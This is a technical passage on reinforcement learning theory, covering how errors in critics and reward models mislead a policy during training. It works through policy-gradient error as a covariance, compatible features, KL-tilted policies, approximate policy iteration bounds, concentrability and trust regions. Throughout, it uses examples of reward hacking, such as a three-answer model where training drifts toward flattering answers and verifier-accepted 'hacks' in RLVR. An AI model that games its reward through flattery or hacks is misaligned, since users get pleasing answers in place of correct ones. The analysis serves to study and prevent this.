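Treat a whole answer $y$ as one action and leave the prompt out of the notation. The gradient of the expected true reward is $\mathbb{E}[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, and the actor follows the same expression with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. Subtracting one from the other, with $e = \hat r - r$ for the critic error, gives

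$$\nabla \hat J(\theta) - \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, e(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

For a value critic, $e$ is the estimated action value minus the true one, and the average is over the states and actions that the current policy visits.

Under the current policy, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has mean zero, so each component of the gradient error is the covariance between the critic error and the corresponding component of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If the critic error is uncorrelated with every component, the gradient is exact at that policy, even when the critic error is large.

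The simplest error, a constant offset, does not mislead the actor. A reward model that overrates every answer by 100 gives the same gradient as a correct one, and so does a model whose offset differs from prompt to prompt. This is fortunate because the Bradley-Terry comparisons used to train most reward models cannot determine the offset. The gap between learned and true reward is a poor warning sign on its own because it includes this harmless offset. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting policy, which removes any constant part.

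An error can correlate with the gradient directions without misleading the actor, as when the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive constant. A small gradient step on the learned reward also raises the true reward as long as $\nabla J \cdot \nabla \hat J$ is positive.

The three-answer example shows how much this depends on the policy. If the actor has one adjustable preference per answer, and a softmax converts these preferences into probabilities, then the gradient with respect to the preference for answer $i$ is $\pi_i(\hat r_i - \hat J)$. The gradient for the true reward has the same form, with true values in place of the critic's estimates.

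| Answer | True gradient, reference policy | Learned gradient, reference policy | True gradient, 40/40/20 policy | Learned gradient, 40/40/20 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.085 | −0.092 | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| Good | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Flattering | −0.005 | 0.003 | −0.88 | 0.40 |

At the reference policy, the two gradients nearly agree because the formula multiplies the error of 8 by a probability of 0.001. For a policy that gives the ordinary, good and flattering answers 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, the same reward model moves the actor in almost the opposite direction from the correct one.

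### The projection argument and compatible features

An actor usually has far fewer parameters than there are states and actions, so most of what a critic could learn makes no difference to it. Konda and Tsitsiklis made this exact. Write $\psi_i$ for the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$ with respect to the actor's $i$-th parameter, and $\langle f, g \rangle_\theta$ for the average of $f \cdot g$ over what the current policy does. The policy gradient is then a list of inner products, and

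$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \langle Q, \psi_i \rangle_\theta = \langle \Pi_\theta Q, \psi_i \rangle_\theta$$

where $\Pi_\theta Q$ is the projection of $Q$, its closest approximation by a weighted sum of the $\psi_i$. The part of $Q$ that the projection discards is orthogonal to every $\psi_i$ and contributes nothing. A critic therefore needs only the projection, and it can represent that if its features span the $\psi_i$.

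Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reached the same result independently. They call a critic $f_w$ compatible with the actor if

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the critic is also a least-squares fit to the current policy's action values. Its remaining error is then uncorrelated with every feature. The features are the actor's gradient directions, so the gradient error is zero.

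Such a critic can badly misjudge individual answers and still give the exact gradient. Take an actor with a single parameter $\theta$ that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\theta x}$ and renormalizes, where $x$ is the answer's warmth (0, 1 or 3, as before). Its one gradient direction is $x - \mathbb{E}[x]$, so the compatible critic is $w(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$. At the reference policy the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$ = 0.0744/0.0976, or about 0.76. The critic then scores the three answers at −0.08, 0.68 and 2.21, against true advantages of −0.09, 0.91 and −5.09. It ranks flattery first and overrates it by 7.3, but the gradient is still exactly right. This actor can only become warmer or colder overall, and at the reference policy a little more warmth raises the average reward.

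When $\theta$ rises to 2, the actor flatters 20% of the time. Keeping the weight at 0.76 gives a gradient of +0.94, while the true gradient is −2.01. Refitting on the current policy's answers would change the weight to −1.63.

The features have to change as well as the weights. For a softmax over weighted features $\phi$, Sutton and colleagues derive the compatible form

$$f_w(s,a) = w^\top \Big[ \phi_{sa} - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \phi_{sb} \Big]$$

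in which the subtracted average moves with the policy. In this case only the centring changes. In a neural network, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to one weight depends on the other weights, so the directions themselves turn during training. A critic whose features spanned the old directions may be unable to express the new ones, and then refitting its weights isn't enough. This is why Konda and Tsitsiklis let the critic's features depend on the actor's parameters, with the actor moving slowly enough for their convergence theorem to apply.

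The compatible features $\psi_i$ can shrink toward zero or become nearly redundant, which leaves the critic's weights poorly determined. Rohanimanesh, Roy and Tedrake (2007), in *Towards Feature Selection In Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved that linearly independent actor features prevent exact redundancy for a common class of Gaussian policies. On a simulated pendulum, features chosen this way led to smooth convergence, while a polynomial set quickly degenerated. They add that the strict conditions are there for the proofs and may not be necessary for stable learning.

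### Errors that are harmless only near the reference policy

The same argument applies to a frozen reward model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study training with a KL penalty so heavy that the policy stays close to the reference. To a good approximation there, two reward functions lead to the same trained policy exactly when their difference $\delta$ satisfies

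$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

This condition gives one equation per actor parameter, and a language model has vastly more possible answers than parameters. Most of the ways a reward model could be wrong are therefore harmless at the reference policy. But the average and the gradient in this condition are both computed at the reference policy, and both change once the actor moves.

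A reward model can overrate an answer without changing the actor's initial gradient. One example adapts a small policy that Gopalan and colleagues use for another purpose. The policy gives three answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and starts at $\theta = 0$. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores the first two answers correctly but gives the third a 3. At the start, changing $\theta$ shifts probability between the first two answers and leaves the third's probability unchanged to first order. The error therefore doesn't affect the gradient of expected reward, which is −1/3 under both the true rewards and the model's scores.

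The actor lowers $\theta$ to favour the second answer. This makes the third answer rarer, and because that answer's score is inflated, lowering $\theta$ further eventually reduces the learned reward. The learned reward peaks at $\theta \approx -1$, where the true reward is 1.42. With the correct reward, the actor would have kept lowering $\theta$, and the true reward would have approached 2. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, but its error was harmless at first and later stopped the actor's progress.

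### When the true reward stops rising

For one important family of policies, we can say exactly when harm begins. A policy tilted toward the learned reward multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\tau \hat r(y)}}{Z(\tau)}, \qquad Z(\tau) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\tau \hat r(y)}$$

If the policy can take any form, this is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with $\tau = 1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty gives a stronger tilt.

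The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\tau$ is the average score under $\pi_\tau$, so the policy's only gradient direction is

$$\frac{d}{d\tau} \log \pi_\tau(y) = \hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[\hat r]$$

Putting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}\big[ r\,(\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[\hat r]) \big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\tau}(r, \hat r)$$

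The true reward rises exactly when it is positively correlated with the learned reward under the tilted policy. The learned reward's rate of change equals its variance, which is never negative, so the learned reward never falls, even when the true reward does. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove the correlation rule for robots that search over plans, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a similar one.

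In the three-answer example, the warmth scores equal the learned rewards, so the one-parameter actor above was already following this path.

| Tilt $\tau$ | Share of flattering answers | True reward | Learned reward | Correlation under the tilted policy | Ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.70 | 98.9% |
| 0.85 | 1.1% | 0.146 | 0.236 | 0.00 | 93.5% |
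| 1 | 1.7% | 0.142 | 0.277 | −0.15 | 91.2% |
| 2 | 19.8% | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.82 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 73.7% | −3.51 | 2.39 | −0.95 | 7.1% |

The true reward peaks when only about one answer in 90 is flattering, and by a tilt of about 1.28 it is back where it started. At the peak the reward model still ranks 93.5% of the policy's own pairs correctly. The covariance has already fallen to zero because it weights each pair by how much is at stake:

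$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r) = \sum_{i<j} \pi_i \pi_j\, (r_i - r_j)(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)$$

A correctly ranked pair of an ordinary and a good answer counts for 1 × 1 = 1. A misranked pair of an ordinary and a flattering answer counts for 5 × 3 = 15 in the opposite direction, so each one cancels 15 of the correctly ranked pairs.

Since $\hat r = r + e$, the covariance in the formula equals $\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Cov}(r, e)$. The true reward therefore falls only if the critic overrates bad answers relative to good ones strongly enough that $\mathrm{Cov}(r, e) < -\mathrm{Var}(r)$. If error and true reward are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under any tilt, because $e^{\tau \hat r}$ factors into $e^{\tau r} e^{\tau e}$, and so the true reward never falls. This argument needs $e^{\tau e}$ to have a finite average, which requires very large errors to be rare enough.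 *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found no heavy tails in the reward models it examined, and therefore attributes the overoptimization seen in practice to dependence between error and true reward.

True reward does not always rise and then fall as optimization increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list three other shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Their theorem that only these four shapes are possible is too strong. Suppose learned scores follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Tilting by $\tau$ then shifts that distribution up by $\tau$, so if true reward oscillates as the learned score increases, its average will also oscillate as $\tau$ increases.

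A similar criterion holds outside this family when the judge only accepts or rejects, such as a program that checks math answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits accepted answers into correct ones and hacks. If $p$ is the share of answers accepted and $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then correctness, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct, is $p(1-h)$. Correctness falls while acceptance rises if the loss from a growing $h$ exceeds the gain from a growing $p$. For example, if acceptance rose from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rose from 10% to 30%, correctness would drop from 45% to 42%.

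### The same reward model under a different optimizer

The tilted policy's true reward never exceeds 0.146. The actor in the previous section had the same reward model and starting policy but followed the plain gradient without a KL penalty, and its true reward came close to 1 before it started flattering.

The two methods treat rare answers differently. The plain gradient multiplies the push on each answer by that answer's probability, so the flattering answer's probability barely changes while good answers come to dominate. Tilting by 1 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer against an ordinary one by $e^3$, or about 20, however rare flattery was initially.

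Shang and colleagues prove that policies trained with plain gradients on the learned and true rewards stay close for a training time $T$ if the two rewards differ only on answers that are improbable at the start. But the permitted starting probability shrinks in proportion to $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $B$ bounds the size of the answers' features. With $B = 1$, each additional unit of training time requires the misjudged answers to be about 22,000 times less probable at the start. So errors on improbable answers are harmless only for a limited time. A KL penalty doesn't extend that time indefinitely, because a fully flexible policy that converges under the penalty ends at the tilted optimum whatever path training took.

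An error can also hold the actor back even when the critic still scores the best answer highest. Shang and colleagues show that a bad answer can gain probability if it scores above the policy's current average and is more common than the best answer, and that the policy may then stall on that bad answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both constraints could teach it both.

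### Why held-out accuracy is a poor test

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. In the three-answer example, accuracy on held-out comparisons drawn from the reference policy would be 98.9% in every row of the table, because neither the test set nor the reward model changes.

Bakshi and Bose measured the quantity that the covariance rule uses. Their robots sample candidate plans around a policy cloned from data and weight them by an exponential of the learned score, which is the tilt above. One scorer for a drawer-opening task had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own candidates. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 per time step on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. In eleven of thirteen settings, the correlation on candidates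 predicted to within 6% how true return first responded to search.

Bakshi and Bose's most accurate scorer, trained on 300 human comparisons, agreed with 97% of held-out judgments. Yet when the search was anything stronger than gentle, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, whereas the cloned policy alone succeeded in 10 out of 10. Bakshi and Bose attribute the failure to 55 pairs whose members the labeller could not tell apart. The planner needed the scorer to order close pairs like these, but a test that uses only pairs people can decide excludes them.

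Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast the actor learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for any fixed gain in reward, true or learned, grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the learned reward's variance under the starting policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, which leaves the actor almost no gradient to follow.

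To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against six reward models on the same scale, using another reward model as the true reward. One of the six ranked answers perfectly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard test answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and the researchers note that the relationship varies with the set of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

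For the first few passes, training on some of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.26. This advantage faded with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes began to fall. The reward models most prone to this had scored well on the standard test answers but poorly on answers sampled from the policy being trained.

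## How a small critic error becomes a large loss

Whether a critic's errors mislead the actor depends on how they line up with the actor's gradient. Since the 1980s, researchers in approximate dynamic programming, the theory of planning with inexact values, have studied how much true reward a policy can lose when they do. Their bounds explain how an error that looks negligible on the training data can ruin a policy.

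### Three worst-case bounds

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute error that a critic makes on any state and action. If the critic is a reward model, a policy's learned return differs from its true return by at most $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned reward. The loss from optimizing the wrong reward fully is

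$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle one is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most $200\epsilon$.

A machine with one state and two buttons reaches this limit. The good button gives a reward of $2\epsilon$ at every press, and the bad button gives none. A reward model that underestimates the good button's reward by $\epsilon$ and overestimates the bad button's by $\epsilon$ gives both the same score. An actor that breaks the tie by always pressing the bad button loses $2\epsilon$ at every step, or $200\epsilon$ in total.

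The factor of 2 is needed only when the critic's errors go in opposite directions. The same proof works if we replace $2\epsilon$ with the largest signed error minus the smallest, which is zero when all the errors are equal. Scherrer's *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (2007) states its bounds for value critics in terms of this range for the same reason.

For a frozen value critic, the proof needs the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$,

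$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The lemma uses the old policy's advantages at the states and actions the new policy visits. To prove it, we write each advantage as the average of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, every value after $V^\pi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the new policy's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the old policy's value at the start.

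Now suppose a frozen critic $\hat Q$ is within $\epsilon$ of the old policy's action values, and the new policy takes the action with the highest score in every state. For any other action $a$,

$$Q^\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s, \pi'(s)) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,a) - 2\epsilon$$

Every advantage in the lemma's sum is therefore at least $-2\epsilon$, so this greedy step lowers the value by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is again $200\epsilon$.

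The two-button example also reaches this limit. If the old policy always presses the good button, then pressing the bad one once and going back to the old policy lowers the return by $2\epsilon$. The two action values therefore differ by $2\epsilon$, and a critic that is wrong by $\epsilon$ on each can score them equally. The new policy presses the bad button at every step, so its total loss is larger than the $2\epsilon$ lost from a single press.

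A critic that estimates state values does slightly less harm, because the actor still uses the correct immediate reward. Kakade and Langford give the limit on the loss as $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove the same limit for a critic within $\epsilon$ of the optimal values, where the loss is measured against the best policy.

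Approximate policy iteration repeats the greedy step, refitting the critic to each new policy. Suppose every refit has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on state values, and let $L_k$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the optimal value and the value of the $k$-th policy. Then

$$L_{k+1} \;\le\; \gamma L_k + 2\gamma\epsilon + \gamma \cdot \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \gamma L_k + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

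Taking the optimal action once and then following the old policy would leave a gap of at most $\gamma L_k$. Letting the flawed critic choose that action costs up to $2\gamma\epsilon$ more. Following the new policy afterwards costs up to the greedy-step loss, discounted by one step. If the rounds continue, the gap ends at or below

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is $19{,}800\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Scherrer credits this bound to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

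*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) generalizes an example from the same book that attains the bound. In its simplest form, the states are numbered from 1, and the actor can either move down one state at zero cost or stay and incur a cost. Staying in state 1 has zero cost, so the best policy moves down to state 1 and never incurs a cost. Staying in state 2 has a cost of $1.98\epsilon$ per step. In each later state, the cost of staying is $1.98\epsilon$ plus 0.99 times the cost of staying in the state below it.

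In each round, errors of $\epsilon$ on two neighbouring states are enough to make staying in one new state look as good as leaving it. The actor learns to leave state 2 but then stays in state 3, learns to leave state 3 but then stays in state 4, and so on. Staying in state 100 forever loses about $12{,}500\epsilon$, and the loss approaches $19{,}800\epsilon$ for states further along the row.

This loss occurs only if the policy keeps changing. Scherrer notes that if the policies converge, the limit falls to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Cycling through recent policies also reduces the loss. In the row of states, the actor would incur the penalty once and then leave, because the previous policy moves down from that state. For value iteration, *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves that cycling through the last $m$ policies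 multiplies the bound by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^m)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 100$, the bound becomes about 63 times smaller.

A frozen value critic has the same greedy policy in every round, so it cannot produce the $19{,}800\epsilon$ loss by this route, but it also cannot guide the actor beyond that policy.

### Largest error and average error

All three bounds depend on the critic's largest error, which developers almost never know. Training reduces the average error on the data, usually squared error, but the critic can still be very wrong on rare cases.

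In the three-answer example, the critic error on the flattering answer is 8, but the average absolute error under the reference policy is 0.008. Because a single answer has no later steps, the bound on the loss is $2\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to the largest error gives a bound of 16, which is useless because the true rewards only range from −5 to 1. Setting it to the average error gives 0.016, but this bound does not hold, because the policy that maximizes the learned reward loses 6 compared with the best policy.

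One response is to minimize the largest error directly. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues did this in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* for planning problems with more than $10^{40}$ states, such as deciding which computer in a network to reboot. They could cover every state without listing them all because each computer's condition depends directly on only a few others. Nobody has a comparable description of the true reward of every possible text, so this method does not carry over to reward models.

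Worst-case bounds can also overstate the loss. With two actions, a critic whose action values are within $\epsilon$ of the true values can reverse the actions' order only if their true values differ by at most $2\epsilon$. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) call this difference the action gap and assume that the probability of a nonzero gap no larger than $x$ is at most $c\,x^{\zeta}$, where $c$ and $\zeta$ depend on the task.

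Under that assumption, the average loss from letting the critic make one choice is at most $2\epsilon \cdot c(2\epsilon)^\zeta$. If $c = \zeta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.01, a tenth of the worst case of 0.1. A rough critic can therefore be good enough when near-ties are rare. The assumption doesn't help in the three-answer example, where the error of 8 is larger than any difference between two true rewards.

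### Concentrability

Average error is still useful if we know how much more often the new policy does what the data contain rarely. For a single answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] \;\le\; C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[|\hat r - r|\big], \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The number $C$ is the simplest concentrability coefficient. The policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the flattering answer, which is 1,000 times as often as the reference policy gave it. The average error therefore grows from 0.008 to 0.008 × 1,000 = 8, the full error on that answer. The loss is 6 rather than 8 because the new policy's learned reward is 2 higher than that of always giving the good answer.

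In a task with many steps, the new policy also changes which states the system visits. Scherrer describes a coefficient due to Munos that covers this case. If the data are distributed over states according to $\nu$, it is

$$C(\nu) = \max_{s, a, s'} \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{\nu(s')}$$

The policy-iteration bound then becomes $2\gamma\, C(\nu)^{1/p} / (1-\gamma)^2$ times an average error on the data. With $p = 1$, the error term is the average absolute error. With $p = 2$, it is the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

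The coefficient is often too large for the bound to be useful. In a task with 10,000 states, deterministic transitions and evenly spread data, $C(\nu)$ is 10,000. With $p = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then 1.98 million times the root-mean-square error. The coefficient is even larger for a language model. Choosing a token always leads to exactly one longer text, so $C(\nu)$ is at least the number of texts the model can reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

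*Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) puts the main variants into one family. Munos's version uses the largest ratio of new to old probability and needs only the average absolute error. A later version by Farahmand and others multiplies the root-mean-square ratio, which is smaller, by the root-mean-square error, which is larger. In the three-answer example, the root-mean-square ratio is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, and the root-mean-square error is about 0.253, so their product is again 8. The second version can give a tighter bound when errors are spread over many answers, but not when all the error is on one rare answer.

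Scherrer and colleagues also found that errors in the last rounds matter most, because each round discounts the errors from earlier rounds. A developer can therefore use most of the data to refit a value critic late in training. This doesn't work for a frozen reward model, which is not refit and so has the same errors in every round.

### Whose behaviour the data must cover

Policy-iteration schemes differ in which policies their data must cover. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares them when each round's greedy step has an average error of $\epsilon$. Ordinary approximate policy iteration needs data that cover the states any sequence of policies might reach, and the coefficient in its loss bound gives extra weight to states that take many steps to reach. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration only needs data that cover the optimal policy. Its coefficient,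 $C_{\pi^*}$, is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data.

| Scheme | What the data must cover | Bound on the loss, up to constants | Rounds, as $\epsilon$ shrinks | Policies kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | Every sequence of policies | $C\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 1 |
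| Conservative policy iteration | The optimal policy | $C_{\pi^*}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | All |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | The optimal policy | $C_{\pi^*}\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | All |

Policy search by dynamic programming uses its newest policy for the first action, the one before it for the second, and so on. Its guarantee is close to that of conservative policy iteration, but it needs far fewer rounds. Scherrer also analyzes a scheme that keeps only the last $m$ policies, which uses less memory but has a weaker guarantee.

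The difference between the coverage coefficients can be infinite. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* gives an example with infinitely many actions, each leading to its own state. No dataset can give all those states a probability above some fixed positive level, so the coefficient for ordinary policy iteration is infinite. However, $C_{\pi^*}$ is 1 if the data come from the optimal policy's visits.

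The bound with the better coefficient, $C_{\pi^*}$, does not hold for a frozen reward model. In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives the good answer 9.9% of the time, so it covers the best policy fairly well and $C_{\pi^*}$ is about 10. Multiplying this by the average error of 0.008 gives a loss of about 0.08, but the actual loss is 6. The difference comes from the last bracket in the proof for a wrong reward, $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, which is the critic's error on the answers of the policy that training produces. Covering the best policy does not limit this error, and choosing the highest score favours overrated answers.

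Conservative policy iteration avoids the problem by measuring true returns again after every policy change. It stops when it finds no policy whose advantage, averaged over the states the current policy visits, exceeds a small threshold. The performance difference lemma then bounds how much worse the final policy can be than the optimal one. The coefficient in this bound accounts for states that the optimal policy visits more often than the final policy does.

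### Mixing in a little of the new policy

The algorithm is called conservative because it does not switch to the greedy policy $\pi'$ outright. It moves to a mixture that follows $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

Mixing in only a share $\alpha$ of the new policy limits the damage from a bad critic. The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so by the lemma only the new policy's share of choices can lose anything, and each loses at most $2\epsilon$. The total loss is therefore at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mixing in 1% of the new policy instead of switching to it fully lowers this limit from $200\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$.

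Mixing also limits the concentrability coefficient. In the three-answer example, if the always-flattering policy replaces the reference policy 1% of the time, the share of flattering answers rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This is an 11-fold increase, compared with 1,000-fold when the always-flattering policy is used every time. The average critic error is about 0.088 instead of 8, and the true reward falls only from 0.094 to 0.043.

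Kakade and Langford also show when a mixture is certain to improve the policy. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of $\pi'$ on the states that the old policy visits, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is the gain if the system kept visiting the same states. The second is a penalty for the change in states, which can begin only after the system takes an action from $\pi'$. If $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, switching completely could lower the value by as much as 188. The guaranteed gain is positive only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0005, and it is at most about 0.0013.

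Such steps are safe but very slow. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm may need up to $72/\epsilon^2$ rounds, where $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated average error. That is 7,200 rounds for an error of 0.1 and 720,000 for an error of 0.01. In exchange, the critic only has to be accurate on average over the states the current policy visits, though in each of those states it must be accurate for every action.

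A frozen critic is unsafe even when the actor takes small steps, because the steps add up. In the two-button example, an actor that mixes in 1% of the bad policy 100 times, using the same frozen critic each time, eventually presses the bad button 63% of the time and loses about $127\epsilon$. Kakade and Langford's algorithm would stop before the first step, because it would run the machine and measure an average advantage of $-2\epsilon$.

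### Trust regions

Mixing policies is awkward for neural networks, because the algorithm has to store every policy it has mixed in. Trust-region methods instead train a single network and limit how far each update can move it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the line from conservative policy iteration through TRPO (trust region policy optimization, 2015) to PPO. TRPO rests on a bound of the same form as the one for mixtures:

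$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D^2$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the gain predicted from the old policy's states, $M$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other.

Language models are usually trained without discounting, so Qi and colleagues derive a version of the bound for answers of up to $T$ tokens. The penalty becomes $2MT(T-1)D^2$, where $M$ is now the largest absolute reward. It grows roughly with the square of the answer length, so the bound soon becomes useless for long answers. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider answers of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The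 classical bound then allows an error of 1,677 in the predicted gain, although the reward never exceeds 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 under stronger assumptions about the policies, but both still exceed the maximum reward.

Qi and colleagues also give a penalty based on the average divergence along an answer, $4M\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the distances at each token. This penalty can limit a loss but can never guarantee a gain, because the predicted gain is at most $2M\bar D$, half the penalty. Li and colleagues are therefore right that guaranteeing improvement requires controlling the largest divergence. Their method excludes an entire answer from the update when the divergence at any token is too large.

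PPO does not enforce either limit exactly. It computes the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its old one, and usually ignores incentives to push the ratio further once it leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues point out that this blocks a rare token from rising from 0.0001 to 0.01, a 100-fold increase that moves only about 0.01 of the probability, but allows a common token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 0.19. They replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence and report more stable training and better results on competition mathematics.

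Making a rare token 100 times more common can raise a fixed critic's average error up to 100-fold. Developers who know only the average error on the training data have to go by this ratio. If they also know that the critic's errors span a small range, they can go by the amount of probability moved instead, because moving a hundredth of the probability onto a token adds at most a hundredth of that range to the average error.

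Like the convergence theorems, these guarantees take the reward as given. With a frozen reward model, a trust region can at best guarantee that the learned reward rises.

### Single answers and long tasks

When a reward model scores a finished answer once, most of the horizon factors disappear. The whole answer counts as one action, so optimizing the wrong reward loses at most $2\epsilon$, however many tokens the answer has. Errors don't compound a second time, because no value estimate feeds into the score. The new policy also can't change which prompts users send, so the reward model only has to cover different answers to the same prompts.

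Coverage of those answers is still a serious problem, because probability ratios multiply across tokens. If each token of a 1,000-token answer becomes just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely, so a critic error that was negligible on average can come to dominate.

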